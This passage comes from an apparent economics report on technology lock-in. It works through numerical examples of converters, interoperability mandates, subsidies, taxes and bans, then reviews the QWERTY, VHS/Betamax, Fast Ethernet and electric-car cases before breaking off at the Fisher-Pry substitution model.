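The example supports the claim in Witt's *"Lock-in" vs. "critical masses"* (1997) that a superior technology has the smaller critical mass, but only while the two technologies are incompatible. Andreozzi replied in *A note on critical masses, network externalities and converters* (2004) that compatibility with the existing standard can give the superior technology the larger critical mass.

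Compatibility often comes from a converter, a device or rule that lets users of one technology enjoy part of the other's network. Suppose a converter gives people who switch a share c of the old network. When m of 100 people have switched, the new technology gives each of them 4 + 0.05 × [m + c(100 − m)], and the old one gives each remaining user 7 − 0.05m. If c is above about 0.6, the first person to switch gains, and everyone else then follows. A weaker converter lowers the critical mass but doesn't eliminate it, and a converter that gives users of the old technology part of the new network raises it.

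| Share of the other network that the converter opens up | Critical mass if only switchers benefit | Critical mass if both sides benefit | Critical mass if only users of the old technology benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 20% | 22 | 25 | 33 |
| 40% | 13 | 17 | 38 |
| 60% | 0 | 0 | 43 |

The incumbent can defend itself with a converter that lets its users reach people who have left (last column). If the converter is perfect, the remaining users lose nothing when others leave, and the challenger needs 60 users instead of 30.

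A one-way converter can also help a worse technology win. Suppose the new technology is worse than the old one by 1, but its users can reach the whole old network. Each switcher gets a benefit of 6 no matter how many people have switched. Each departure reduces the benefit of the old technology by 0.05, so its remaining users are worse off than the switchers once more than 20 people have left. The worse but compatible technology therefore has a critical mass of 20, compared with 30 for the incompatible technology that is better by 2. A perfect two-way converter removes this danger because every user can reach all 100 people from either technology, so only quality matters.

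A perfect one-way converter is worth up to 2 to the first person who moves to the better technology, and nothing to anyone once everyone has left the old network. Its maker therefore has to recover the cost quickly, or someone else has to pay for it.

The example gives little support to Dolfsma and Leydesdorff's advice that a losing firm dissolve its own network effects. A challenger that gave up a one-way converter with a 40% share would raise its critical mass from 13 to 30, and would gain only if dropping compatibility improved the product by more than 1.75. They illustrate the advice with a browser that Yahoo gave away after losing to Microsoft's Explorer, but it was Netscape that lost to Explorer. Giving a product away also tends to enlarge its network rather than dissolve it.

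Breaking lock-in with a converter is harder in Arthur's model, where earlier adopters never switch. A two-way converter that opens up a share c of each network to users of the other multiplies the larger network's advantage by 1 − c. Before lock-in, a converter with a 50% share raises the lead needed for lock-in from 60 to 120, so lock-in takes four times as long on average. After lock-in, when A leads by 1,770, the converter must open up nearly 97% of the other network before people with a natural preference for B choose it again. A near-perfect converter is a practical way to make the kind of network change that broke lock-ins in Leydesdorff and Van den Besselaar's simulations, and it lets adopters keep the benefits of a large network.

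### Rules that require interoperability

A regulator can order the creation of a converter. Dolfsma and Leydesdorff give the example of a competition authority that makes Microsoft publish the Windows source code so that other firms can design compatible products. Most of the measured evidence comes from other markets.

The best-measured case is India's Unified Payments Interface, which lets users of different payment apps pay one another. A large digital wallet that started earlier required both payer and payee to have an account, until the Reserve Bank of India ordered such closed systems to become interoperable and the wallet joined the shared one. *Integrating Fragmented Networks* (Copestake, Kirti and colleagues, 2025) compares districts where users had been split between the two systems with districts where most had been on one of them. Over the following year, digital payments grew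 more in the divided districts, by an extra amount equal to 93% of those districts' average before the connection. Most of the extra growth came from new users, and digital payments also rose relative to cash withdrawals.

This fits the arithmetic of critical mass, with cash as the old technology in India. Suppose that 64 of 100 users have the old technology and get a benefit of 5.2 each, while two better challengers, incompatible with each other, have 18 users each, who get 4.9. Both challengers will lose users to the old technology. If a rule joins the two networks, each of their users gets 5.8, and the old technology loses all its users instead.

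The districts differed to begin with, so Copestake and colleagues also compared matched districts and used distance from the cities where the wallet first launched as a source of variation in how divided users were. The results held under both methods. Their national figure, a rise of more than 50% in digital payments in the year after the connection, is less direct because it uses the least divided districts as the baseline and assumes that interoperability had no effect where everyone was already on one system. They think this makes the figure too low.

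The study therefore measures how much a rule helps two networks that have split a market. It provides little evidence on whether the same rule would unseat a single locked-in network that everybody already uses. It also covers a short period, in a country where the state had already supplied the infrastructure. Elsewhere, private firms that must share a network may invest less in it, and Copestake and colleagues warn that Indian apps may find ways to rebuild network effects on top of the shared system.

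The European Union's Digital Markets Act targets established networks by requiring Meta to let other messaging services exchange messages with WhatsApp and Messenger. According to the European Commission, the requirement began with one-to-one messages on WhatsApp in March 2024 and on Messenger that September, expanded to group chats in September 2025, and will cover calls from September 2027. A few services, including BirdyChat, have connected. The Commission's *DMA Review*, published in April 2026, found it too early to assess the rule's effect, so it did not extend the rule to social networks.

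### What a subsidy has to pay for

In the 100-user example, nobody switches if the payment for switching is 2.9, but everyone does if it is 3. The two technologies do not share the market at any payment level, which is the razor-edge that Arthur warned of.

This all-or-nothing response helps a government that wants the new technology to win. The first switcher needs a payment of slightly more than 2.95, the next 2.85, and so on down to 0.05 for the thirtieth. If people switch quickly enough that each needs only one payment, the total is 45, and the 100 users together then gain 200 in every later period. Moving them to a technology that is worse by 2 would take 70 payments and cost 245. A mistaken subsidy therefore costs more than a well-chosen one, but it can succeed, and the market will stay on the worse technology after the payments stop.

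In Arthur's model, a government can pay only new adopters, and the total cost depends on how early it acts. The table shows this cost for the worked example, assuming everyone who adopts B receives just enough to attract people who prefer A. The payment needed shrinks as B catches up.

| A's lead when the subsidy begins | First payment | Adopters paid | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| −50 (B leads by 50) | 0.1 | 10 | 0.5 |
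| 0 | 0.6 | 60 | 18 |
| 60 | 1.2 | 120 | 72 |
| 1,770 | 18.3 | 1,830 | about 16,700 |

Both the size and the number of the payments grow with the lead, so the total cost rises roughly with the square of the lead. This is why Arthur advised tilting the process at the outset. But a government knows least about the technologies at that stage. Arthur pointed to the controversy over solar energy subsidies as a sign that a technology's eventual returns are hard to judge, and noted that exploring many unknown paths also has costs.

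He also considered a way to pay for exploration without choosing a winner. Early adopters of an undeveloped technology could receive limited rights to compensation from later users, much as a patent holder does. But if the rights covered only one variant, later users would choose another, and if they covered a whole technology, such as steam propulsion, they would discourage others from exploring it.

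A subsidy's lasting effect depends on where adoption stands when it ends. Weber (2014), in *Facilitating adoption of Internet technologies and services with externalities via cost subsidization*, studied a service that people can join or leave at any time, with a regular fee and a benefit that grows with the share of the population using it. The number of users moves towards the number who would gain from using the service. With strong network effects, there can be two stable levels of adoption, one near zero and one near full adoption, separated by an unstable level. To have a lasting effect, the subsidy has to carry adoption past the unstable level before it ends.

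Suppose that 10,000 people might use such a service, which costs 12 a month. Its value to them apart from the network is spread evenly from 0 to 10 a month, and the network would be worth another 20 a month to each of them if everyone joined. The unstable level is 20%. If 19% of people have joined, the service is worth its price to only 18%, so it shrinks, whereas if 21% have joined, it is worth its price to 22%, so it grows. If the number of users moves a tenth of the way each month towards the number who would gain, Weber's equations give the cost of reaching 20% from nothing.

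| Monthly subsidy per user | Months to reach 20% | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Never | – |
| 2.1 | 30 | 35,600 |
| 3 | 11 | 27,000 |
| 5 | 5 | 23,400 |
| 12, falling to 8 | 2 | 21,500 |

The last row is Weber's "quickest adoption" subsidy, which makes the service worthwhile for everyone from the first day. It is also the cheapest here, because with a smaller subsidy the provider has to keep paying existing users while newcomers join slowly. Weber found that the fastest subsidy is not always the cheapest, and that this depends on the cost, the strength of the network effect and the spread of tastes. In all cases the provider has to know the unstable level, because stopping slightly short of it wastes the whole sum.

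### A tax that can be lifted

A tax closes the same gap of 2.95 by making the old technology less attractive. Suppose a government slowly raises the tax on each user of the old technology from zero.

If the tax is below 2.95, nobody switches, because each user is still better off staying with the majority. Just above 2.95, the first user gains by switching, each switch widens the gap by 0.1 in the new technology's favour, and all 100 users switch. With a tax of 3, switching is the better choice whatever the other users do, so nobody has to guess what they will do.

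The government can then remove the tax, and nobody goes back. A user who returned alone would get 2.05 instead of 9, so sending people back would take a tax of more than 6.95 on the new technology. With no tax, the market can therefore be in either state, depending on whether the tax was once above 2.95. This dependence on past values of a control is called hysteresis, and it allows a temporary tax to have a permanent effect.

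If the government lifts the tax when only 20 people have moved, the old technology gives each user 6 and the new one 5, so they return to the old one. Once more than 30 have moved, it can lift the tax without users switching back. The tax falls on users who are slow to move, at up to 3 each for every period they stay, but if the government announces it in advance and users believe the announcement, it may collect almost nothing.

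Keeping the tax small also gives some protection against a bad switch. If both technologies have equally strong network effects, a tax below 4.95 cannot make anyone switch on their own to a new technology that is no better than the old one. In Arthur's model the tax takes longer to work because existing users keep what they bought. Like the subsidy, it has to last until new adopters outnumber them.

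### Taxing both technologies

Singling out the incumbent for a tax is politically difficult. *Catastrophe by Design in Population Games* (Leonardos, Sakos and colleagues, 2020) instead proposes a temporary tax that takes the same fraction of every user's payoff, whichever technology they use. The tax works because users in the model sometimes try the option with the lower payoff, and they do so more often when the difference in payoffs is small. The odds that a user chooses the old technology over the new one are e^(Δ/T), where Δ is the old technology's current payoff advantage and T measures the tendency to experiment. The tax shrinks Δ, which has the same effect as raising T.

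The 100-user example fits their equations exactly. The table shows what happens to the old technology as T rises.

| T | Users of the old technology where the market rests | Level below which the old technology collapses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 70 |
| 0.5 | 99.7 | 76 |
| 0.75 | 97.5 | 81 |
| 0.9 | 92 | 88 |
| 0.91 | 90 | 90 |
| Above 0.91 | None | None |

At first only a few people experiment with the new technology, and the old one's resting point remains stable. Meanwhile, the old technology's collapse level rises, because experimenters shrink its network and reduce the advantage of staying in it. When T reaches about 0.91, the resting point and the collapse level meet and both disappear, which mathematicians call a saddle-node bifurcation or fold catastrophe. Beyond that point, the only resting point left has practically everyone on the new technology, and the market moves there. When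 the tax ends and T falls again, the old technology's resting point reappears at close to 100 users, but the market is now far below the collapse level and stays on the new technology. In an example from Leonardos and colleagues, the old technology's share drops from 69% to 15% at the bifurcation and then to zero after the tax ends.

They proved that the design still works under bounded disturbances to the market, and for network effects of any strength that favour a single network. They intend it for cryptocurrency mining. Most mining used "proof of work", which consumes a great deal of electricity, although an alternative called "proof of stake" was available. They argue that a temporary tax on exchanges between all cryptocurrencies and ordinary money would push miners towards proof of stake.

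The design depends heavily on how much people experiment before the tax. A tax at rate τ divides T by 1 − τ. If T starts at 0.5, a tax of just over 45% is enough, but if it starts at 0.1, the tax has to exceed 89%. If T starts at zero, as in the formal statement of the design, no proportional tax works, because cutting both payoffs by the same fraction never changes which is larger. Even the 45% tax takes about 3.2 from each user, more than the 2.95 needed from a tax on the incumbent alone, although the government could return the money in equal sums.

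A uniform tax moves the market towards the technology that people would prefer if users were evenly split, which is not always the better one. Suppose the new technology had no value of its own but a stronger network effect, worth 0.08 per user. If everyone used it, each person would get 8, against 7 if everyone used the old one. At an even split, though, the old technology gives 4.5 and the new one 4. A uniform tax would therefore never dislodge the old technology, and if the market had already moved to the new one, a high enough tax would send it back.

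### Banning or replacing the old technology

Eshaghi Gordji, Abounoori and Berahman (2026), in *Changing the Game*, argue that taxes, subsidies and additional options often fail where removing the old option succeeds. They assume that people stay with the existing arrangement as long as nobody gains by switching alone. In their example, two players each get 3 from the old action and would each get 5 if both switched to the new one, but a player who switches alone gets 1.

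Adding a better option does not help under this assumption, because the old arrangement survives. A ban removes it, and so does a tax of more than 2 on the old action, since a player then gains by switching alone. Eshaghi Gordji and colleagues make their result for taxes conditional on the size of the tax, so their broader preference for bans rests on the view that actual taxes are usually too small.

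A ban has practical advantages. The government does not need to know the critical mass or the size of the gap, and everyone knows from the fixed date when the others will move. If there are several alternatives, however, users may scatter among them. Eshaghi Gordji and colleagues therefore prefer replacement, which removes the old option and names its successor. In their example, a city bans diesel buses without setting a common electric standard, and its transport agencies and suppliers may not know which technology to turn to.

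A ban forces a switch even when the new technology is worse. If the new technology in the 100-user example were worse by 2, a ban on the old one would cut everyone's payoff from 7 to 5. Lifting the ban would not reverse the switch, because a user who went back alone would get only 2.05. A tax of 3 would have left everyone on the old technology.

### Public purchases and market information

A large public body can move a market by changing its own equipment. Dolfsma and Leydesdorff mention proposals that public agencies adopt Linux for this reason. If agencies make up 30 of the 100 users and switch together, each gets 5.5 instead of 7 until the others follow, so together they lose 45 per period. The same agencies could not force a switch to a technology that was worse by 2, because its critical mass is 70 users.

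Buying the trailing technology, as Dolfsma and Leydesdorff advise, can keep both in use. In Arthur's worked example, a government could wait until either technology leads by 61 and then buy one unit of the other, which reduces the lead to 60 and prevents lock-in. In the long run, the government would buy about one unit for every 121 private adopters. If it began when A already led by 1,770, it would have to buy 1,710 units of B at once before anyone else would choose B again.

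The purchases are cheap compared with the network value adopters lose when the market stays balanced. After 10,000 adoptions, the next newcomer loses 50 in network value under an even split, which protects a natural preference worth 0.6. A government would need other reasons to accept that loss. Besides independence from a single supplier, Dolfsma and Leydesdorff mention the losing side's skills, which may be useful later. A good two-way converter would preserve both and restore most of the lost network value.

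Their suggestion that governments withhold market shares from adopters makes sense only before lock-in. It costs the government little and slows the rush towards whichever technology is ahead, though sellers may publish the figures themselves. After lock-in, it hinders a switch. If 40 of the 100 users have moved, the other 60 should follow, since each would get 6.05 instead of 5. But if they believe that only 10 have moved, they will expect to get 4.55 by switching and may stay where they are. A government that wants them to switch should publish the challenger's user numbers as soon as the challenger passes its critical mass, and has reason to withhold them until then.

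## Keyboards, video recorders and cars as test cases

Forcing a switch makes sense only if the market has settled on the wrong technology. Economists disagree about how often that happens, and much of their argument concerns a few well-known products. Three questions help in judging each: whether returns were increasing, whether the losing technology was better, and whether anyone could have escaped the winning one. A case can count as lock-in even if the losing technology was not better.

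### How QWERTY won

Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, and his backer James Densmore designed the QWERTY keyboard in the early 1870s. The metal typebars of their machine hung in a circle, and neighbouring bars jammed when a typist struck them in quick succession. According to Kay, in *QWERTY and the search for optimality*, the two men solved this by giving neighbouring bars to letters that seldom follow one another in English. Kay tested the idea on Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi*, which has about 145,000 words. Letters on neighbouring bars came together 146 times with QWERTY and would have done so 2,358 times with the later Dvorak layout. QWERTY was therefore much the better layout for the first machines. (Its origin is still in dispute. Language Log's *QWERTY forever* quotes a rival theory that links it to the telegraph.)

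That advantage did not last. By the 1880s, inventors had built typewriters with no typebars to jam, and two of these, the Hammond and the Blickensderfer, came with the "Ideal" keyboard. Its home row held DHIATENSOR, ten letters that can spell more than 70% of English words. QWERTY's lead was still tiny, since David estimates that the United States had little more than 5,000 QWERTY machines at the start of the decade.

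In David's account, QWERTY won because of touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s. Teachers first taught it on the Remington, which had QWERTY. Offices then preferred machines that trained typists could use, and new typists preferred to learn the layout offices used. Between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of machines without typebars began to offer QWERTY too. This resembles Arthur's example of FORTRAN, in which early adopters have good reason to choose a technology and later ones inherit it.

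Liebowitz and Margolis disputed a more popular version of the story, in which QWERTY won because Frank McGurrin, supposedly the only touch typist in the world, won a contest on a Remington in Cincinnati in July 1888. Other contests from around that time, listed in their *Typing Errors* (Reason, 1996), show that the competitors QWERTY beat were capable. McGurrin won one in New York that August at 95.8 words a minute, with May Orr close behind at 95.2. The following February, Thomas Osborne typed 142 words a minute for five minutes on a Caligraph, which had a different layout, and a colleague typed 129 blindfolded.

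This rules out an explanation based on a single typist, but not David's. Puffert points out that David gave the Cincinnati contest only a modest role, as an advertisement for touch typing. David's main claim was that independent schools and manuals taught QWERTY first. Liebowitz and Margolis replied that rival manufacturers could have trained typists themselves, but gave no evidence that they did so in the years that mattered. So returns were probably increasing, although nobody has measured how strongly the supply of typists influenced the choice of machine.

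### How much faster is Dvorak?

August Dvorak, a professor at the University of Washington, patented his keyboard layout in 1936. It puts the most common letters on the home row to reduce finger movement. David's evidence that it was better came mainly from US Navy experiments, which reportedly showed that faster typing would repay the cost of retraining within ten days. He concluded that the industry had standardised on "the wrong system".

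Many writers had cited the Navy study, but Liebowitz and Margolis had great difficulty finding it. They located a copy in the attic of a Vermont farmhouse, the headquarters of Dvorak International. The table lists the study with the other tests in their account and a later simulation.

| Test | Who typed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| US Navy, 1944 | 14 typists retrained on Dvorak; 18 given more practice on QWERTY | Speed up 75% on Dvorak and 28% on QWERTY |
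| Australian Post Office, 1953 | Not stated | No advantage for Dvorak until the testers changed the procedure |
| US General Services Administration, mid-1950s | 10 typists retrained on Dvorak; 10 of matched skill kept on QWERTY | Over 100 hours to regain the old speed, then slower progress than the QWERTY group |
| Western Electric, 1973 | 6 typists retrained on Dvorak | 2.6% above their old speed after 104 hours |
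| Oregon State University, 1978 | Typists retrained on Dvorak | At most 97.6% of their old speed after 100 hours |
| Norman and Fisher, 1981 | Computer simulation of expert typing | Dvorak about 5% faster |

The Navy result is less decisive than it looks because the testers measured the two groups differently. They compared each Dvorak typist's first test with the last. For the QWERTY group, they compared the average of the first four tests with the average of the last four, which counted some of the early improvement as part of the starting speed. Liebowitz and Margolis calculated that averaging the first four tests was enough to cut the QWERTY group's measured gain almost by half, so the true gain may have been close to 50%. The report does not explain how the Navy chose either group. Earle Strong, who ran the government test of the 1950s, reported that Dvorak had conducted the Navy experiment.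 Dvorak was then the Navy's leading specialist in time-and-motion studies, and he owned the patent on the keyboard.

Strong's test was better designed, because it gave both groups further training. The trials of 1973 and 1978 did not, so they cannot separate the effect of the layout from the effect of practice. More recent work also finds that Dvorak is slow to learn for people who already type. *Analysis of Alternative Keyboards Using Learning Curves* (Anderson, Mirka and colleagues, 2009) compared several unconventional keyboards. *Analyzing Turkish F and Turkish E keyboard layouts using learning curves* (2019) describes a 2009 trial in which typists soon recovered their speed on split QWERTY keyboards but needed much longer on Dvorak.

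Dvorak's advantage over QWERTY for expert typists is probably a few per cent. Norman and Fisher (1981), in *Why Alphabetic Keyboards Are Not Easy to Use*, concluded from their simulation that the gain did not justify a change. Norman later told Puffert that he estimated the difference at about 10%. Liebowitz and Margolis support their view that Dvorak has no clear advantage by citing ergonomic studies that found average gains of 2.3%, 5% and 6.2%.

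If retraining takes 100 hours of work and makes a typist 5% faster, the typist needs 2,000 hours at the new speed to make up the lost time. That is about a year of full-time typing, or eight years for someone who types an hour each working day. If the gain is 2.3%, the full-time typist needs more than two years. These periods are far longer than ten days, and Strong's results suggest that the same hours of training on QWERTY would have helped at least as much.

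A beginner has no QWERTY skill to lose. If Dvorak has a 5% advantage and takes as long to learn as QWERTY, a beginner who goes on to type 250 hours a year would save about 12 hours a year by using it. That is enough to prefer Dvorak if nobody else's keyboard mattered, but a small inconvenience at school or work would outweigh it. Kay (2011), in *Separating Myth from Probability in the Origins and Evolution of QWERTY*, therefore reads the critics' own figures as support for David, because a product that is a few per cent better should gain ground in ordinary competition, and Dvorak has not.

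Computers offer a partial test of that argument. David noted that the Apple IIc, a home computer of the 1980s, had a switch that instantly changed its keyboard to Dvorak, and modern operating systems do the same in software. Since then, people who prefer Dvorak have hardly needed anyone else to adopt it, yet few people have switched, so network effects can't be the whole explanation. The gain is small, retraining is slow, and most people learn to type before they think about layouts. On phones, Dvorak may even be worse than QWERTY. Digitopoly's *Vox gets QWERTY wrong* (2017) suggests that predictive typing works worse on Dvorak because its vowels sit together.

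### Harmless history and remediable error

The dispute over typing speeds is also a dispute about what would count as a market failure. Liebowitz and Margolis sort path dependence into three degrees. In the first, history matters but does no harm, as when a firm's investment this year depends on the machines it already owns. In the second, people later regret the outcome, but they could not have known better at the time, or a better outcome would have cost more than it was worth. In the third, a better path was available, someone could have known it, and it would have been worth the cost. Only the third is a remediable error, and Liebowitz and Margolis doubt that anyone has found an example.

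To meet that test, an outcome has to be both regrettable afterwards and remediable beforehand. QWERTY does not meet it, because the Dvorak layout did not exist in the 1890s and nobody has shown that retraining would have paid for itself. In *QWERTY in the Long Run*, Langlois (2009) objected that Andreas Reinstaller and Werner Hölzl had not engaged with this standard when they defended David the same year.

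David (1999) rejected the standard itself in *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!* He was answering the economic historian Deirdre McCloskey, who had asked why an insurance company with 3,000 typists had not found it profitable to adopt a better keyboard. David called this test circular because it amounts to saying that markets cannot fail, since they would correct any failure. He also argued that economic theory gives no reason to expect the best technology to win once positive feedback is present, so those who think it did should have to prove it.

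David is right about the circularity, because non-adoption is weak evidence about quality when adoption depends on what others do. But this objection does not apply to Strong's trial or the ergonomic studies, which measured typing directly. His argument about the burden of proof is also incomplete. If theory creates no presumption about whether the winner is better or worse, David still needed evidence for his claim that QWERTY was worse.

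His other replies are stronger. Path dependence would matter even if every possible outcome were equally efficient, because different outcomes reward different people. An assessment of QWERTY should also count its costs over a century of manual and electric machines, which a comparison on a modern keyboard omits. David also saw no conflict between accident and design. He used "historical accident" to mean that the people who made the choice acted for reasons unconnected with its later consequences, and Sholes's worry about jamming is such a reason. Kay's finding that the layout was cleverly engineered is therefore compatible with David's account of how it survived, though it undermines the idea that QWERTY was poor from the start.

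Puffert describes a case with a much larger loss, the small coal wagons that ran on British railways until the middle of the twentieth century. According to the historian Peter Scott, larger wagons controlled by the railways would have cut operating costs by about 56% and earned society a return of about 24% a year on the investment. But the collieries owned many of the wagons, regulation required the railways to carry them or pay compensation, and the savings came only once most of the old wagons were gone. The change came when the government nationalised the railways and the coal industry after the Second World War.

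Even this may not satisfy the strictest definition, because Scott did not estimate what changing the rules earlier would have cost. Puffert sees that as a weakness in the definition. If a loss this large counts only as second-degree path dependence, the second degree deserves more attention than Liebowitz and Margolis give it.

### VHS, Betamax and the DVD

The contest between two video recorder formats, from the mid-1970s to the mid-1980s, differs from the keyboard case because each format had an owner. Sony sold Betamax first, and JVC followed with VHS. Arthur argued that VHS won because rental shops stocked more films for the format with more users, and new buyers chose the format with more films.

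That feedback was real, but in Puffert's account, Michael Cusumano and colleagues found that VHS already had a strong lead when the rental market appeared. They traced the lead to the companies' strategies. JVC shared its format with several large manufacturers, and the group quickly built a lot of factory capacity. JVC also chose a longer playing time, while Sony chose a smaller cassette, which at first could not hold a whole American football game. Feedback then followed among manufacturers and distributors, who joined VHS because they saw others joining it. Richard Rosenbloom, one of Cusumano's co-authors, told Puffert that they did so largely because they foresaw a market in recorded films.

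Arthur had suggested only tentatively that Betamax was better, based on its reputation for picture quality. Liebowitz and Margolis presented substantial evidence that it was not better for ordinary buyers, who cared more about playing time. Liebowitz later added that the larger VHS cassette allowed the tape to run faster, which gave a better picture for any given playing time. If so, the advantage was permanent and VHS deserved to win. Even if the advantage was temporary, Betamax lost despite its early start, which counts against the idea that whoever comes first wins.

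Arthur's account has a point of "no return", after which shops stock only the winner's tapes. Park (2004), in *Strategic Maneuvering and Standardization*, estimated what would have happened in the American market if Sony had acted differently. Sony's actual manoeuvres against VHS interrupted the trend only briefly, but in his simulations Park found no irreversible critical mass, meaning no number of VHS users beyond which Sony could not recover. Sony could have reversed the market with a large enough strategic advantage, and the advantage it needed depended on the gap between the two installed bases and on what buyers expected others to adopt.

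The two views are closer than they look. In Arthur's model, a large enough payment to new adopters can always reverse a lock-in, but the payment needed grows with the lead. The point of no return comes when nobody is willing to pay that much. Park's result is therefore good evidence against a fixed threshold, but it does not show that a comeback would have been profitable. The result also depends on estimates of how buyers would have responded to offers that Sony never made.

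VHS eventually lost to the DVD, which went on sale in the United States in 1997. Weekly DVD rentals overtook VHS rentals in 2003, and by 2006 the big film studios had largely stopped releasing films on tape. Dolfsma and Leydesdorff attribute the change to the disc's wider uses, such as data storage.

DVD players also played music CDs, so buyers could use their existing collections from the first day, much as with a one-way converter. The first players could not record, but households could keep their old recorder beside the new player and so stay in the VHS network. Puffert notes that the manufacturers had also agreed on a single format beforehand, which avoided another format war like the one between VHS and Betamax. Belonging to the VHS network was therefore a much weaker reason to turn down the DVD's better picture than it would have been to turn down a second kind of tape.

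### Fast Ethernet and the early lead that failed

An early lead in office computer networks never became a lock-in. In the early 1990s, companies wanted local networks faster than ordinary Ethernet, the standard way of linking computers in a building. A fibre-optic system called FDDI had offered ten times Ethernet's speed since the late 1980s. Fast Ethernet, which was as fast as FDDI, became an official standard only in 1995 but later dominated.

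Fontana (2008), in *Competing technologies and market dominance*, gives two reasons why an early technology can lose in this way. Consistently poor expectations about it made its head start ineffective, and then new categories of buyers arrived with particular applications in mind and strengthened a competing version. Fontana adds that this is more likely when buyers already know the competing version well, and most buyers in this market already ran Ethernet.

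Both reasons fit Arthur's model with small changes. A buyer who expects a technology to be abandoned gives little weight to its present users, so its lead attracts few such buyers. New kinds of buyer can shift the balance between the two types of adopter. Suppose a technology locks in once it leads by 60 adopters. One that leads by 30 has a 75% chance of winning if the two types arrive in equal numbers. That chance falls to about 30% if 51% of newcomers prefer the rival, and to below 1% if 55% do.

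Before lock-in, a modest change in who is buying can cancel a substantial lead, but in Arthur's model the same change would have no effect after lock-in. Fast Ethernet therefore shows how a market can avoid lock-in to its first leader, but is weak evidence on how a market can escape lock-in.

### Steam, petrol and electric cars

Petrol cars started behind at the turn of the twentieth century, when American factories made about 1,700 steam cars, 1,600 electric cars and 900 petrol cars. Within ten years, petrol cars outnumbered the other two together by almost twenty to one. Returns increased as more petrol cars were built, because manufacturers learned from building engines and each new car made it more worthwhile to open filling stations and train mechanics.

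Arthur thought that small events might have helped petrol cars to win. He cited a petrol car's victory in an 1895 Chicago race, which may have inspired Ransom Olds to build petrol cars in quantity, and a 1914 outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease, which led towns to remove the horse troughs where steam cars took on water. The outbreak could have finished off steam cars, but it came too late to explain petrol's win, since petrol already had an enormous lead by 1914.

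Whether steam would have been better with equal development is also unsettled, and Arthur acknowledged that engineers disagreed. The answer depends on how much another century of work would have improved the steam engine. Electric cars are easier to judge. They were clean, quiet and easy to start, and they suited short trips in town, but their batteries were heavy and their range was short. For long journeys in 1910, petrol was the better choice, regardless of what other drivers had bought.

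In *Escaping Lock-in* (1996), Robin Cowan and Staffan Hultén listed six kinds of event that could help electric cars come back: a crisis in the existing technology, regulation, a technological breakthrough, a change in tastes, niche markets and new scientific results. Most of these have since occurred in some form. Climate science and urban air pollution led governments to regulate exhaust emissions, and tastes shifted once electric cars became quick and fashionable.

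The largest change was in batteries. Lithium-ion batteries improved through use in other markets while hardly anyone was buying electric cars. Sony first sold them in 1991 for video cameras, and manufacturers then made them in huge numbers for telephones and laptops. BloombergNEF, a research company, estimates that the average price of a battery pack fell from more than $1,000 per kilowatt-hour in 2010 to about $115 in 2024.

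In its *Global EV Outlook 2025*, the International Energy Agency counted more than 17 million electric cars sold in 2024, over a fifth of all new cars, and expected the share to pass a quarter in 2025. In China it was already almost half. These figures include plug-in hybrids, which also burn petrol and made up more than a third of electric car sales. A plug-in hybrid is a converter in the sense used earlier, because its owner can use chargers where they exist and filling stations elsewhere. Drivers with a parking space could also charge at home from the existing electricity network, so electric cars did not need an entirely new network. Public charging points had passed five million by the end of 2024.

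Norway has gone furthest in switching to electric cars. It exempted them from purchase taxes for decades while taxing petrol cars heavily, and battery cars took 89% of new sales in 2024 and about 96% in 2025. Since 2023 the government has charged value-added tax on the part of an electric car's price above 500,000 kroner. The share has kept rising anyway, which suggests the market is past its critical mass, though petrol cars are still taxed and nobody has tested what buyers would do if they weren't.

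A rising market share does not prove that a new technology can grow without support. Germany's government ended purchase subsidies abruptly in December 2023, and sales of battery cars fell by about 27% the following year. They recovered in 2025, when European emission limits tightened and manufacturers brought out cheaper models. Batteries, subsidies and regulation all changed together in these years, so sales figures alone are not enough to separate their effects.

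### Can buyers and firms coordinate?

Spulber (2008), in *Unlocking Technology*, argues that such cases are rare because people have strong reasons to avoid them. A few buyers can agree among themselves which technology to adopt. When there are many buyers, firms can coordinate them through prices, marketing and standards. Firms also profit from making products compatible, so buyers often get the benefits of a large network without all choosing the same product. Spulber adds that network effects matter mainly in communications, computing and some electronics, where companies have long experience of connecting rival systems.

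The DVD supports this argument, since competing manufacturers agreed on one format. The history of railway gauges in North America also supports it. Puffert recounts that companies settled on a common gauge fairly quickly once long-distance traffic made it worthwhile. Spulber also recalls that the European Commission expected Microsoft's Media Player to dominate its rivals, but that Adobe's Flash Player and Apple's iTunes rose instead.

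But the argument depends on someone being able to collect the gains from coordination. Sony and JVC each had a reason to invest in a format, while nobody could earn much by persuading the world's typists to change keyboards. British coal wagons had many scattered owners, none of whom could have achieved the large potential savings alone, so the change had to wait for nationalisation. Spulber is also too quick to confine network effects to electronics. Railways have them, and so do farms, according to Puffert's survey. Farmers who use insects to control pests depend on their neighbours not spraying, because drifting pesticide kills the insects.

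Some of the disagreement comes from definitions. Spulber counts a technology as locked in only if it is inferior and the government has to intervene. This report uses a broader definition, under which a technology is locked in if newcomers would keep choosing it even if payoffs shifted a little. Lock-in in this sense is more common and less alarming. The table gives a verdict on each case.

| Case | Were returns increasing? | Was the loser better? | Was escape possible? | Verdict |
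|---|---|---|---|---|
| QWERTY against Dvorak | Yes, through typists' skills; much weaker since computers | Probably by a few per cent, on later machines only | Yes for individuals, but slow to repay | Lock-in at a small cost; today mostly habit and retraining |
| VHS against Betamax | Yes, through the trade and later through film rental | No good evidence that it was | In Park's simulations, with a large enough advantage | Lock-in, with no clear error |
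| VHS against DVD | Yes | The DVD was better, and won | Yes | Breakout, ending in reversal |
| Early fast networks against Fast Ethernet | Yes | No sign that the early leader was better | The market never closed | Neither |
| Petrol against steam | Yes | Unsettled | Steam never recovered | Lock-in, perhaps to the better engine |
| Petrol against electric | Yes | Not for long journeys in 1910; increasingly so since batteries improved | Yes, with public support | Lock-in for most of a century; near-complete reversal in Norway's new-car market and a breakout under way elsewhere |

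## What market data and laboratory experiments show

Economists chose keyboards and video recorders as examples partly because the outcomes looked odd, so those cases cannot show how often a market settles on the wrong technology. Other researchers have looked for patterns across many products, measured network effects directly, or set up small markets in the laboratory, where the experimenter decides which technology is better.

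### What substitution curves reveal

The best-known regularity comes from Fisher and Pry (1971), in *A simple substitution model of technological change*. They described the replacement of an old technology by a new one with the formula

f/(1 − f) = e^(2α(t − t₀)),

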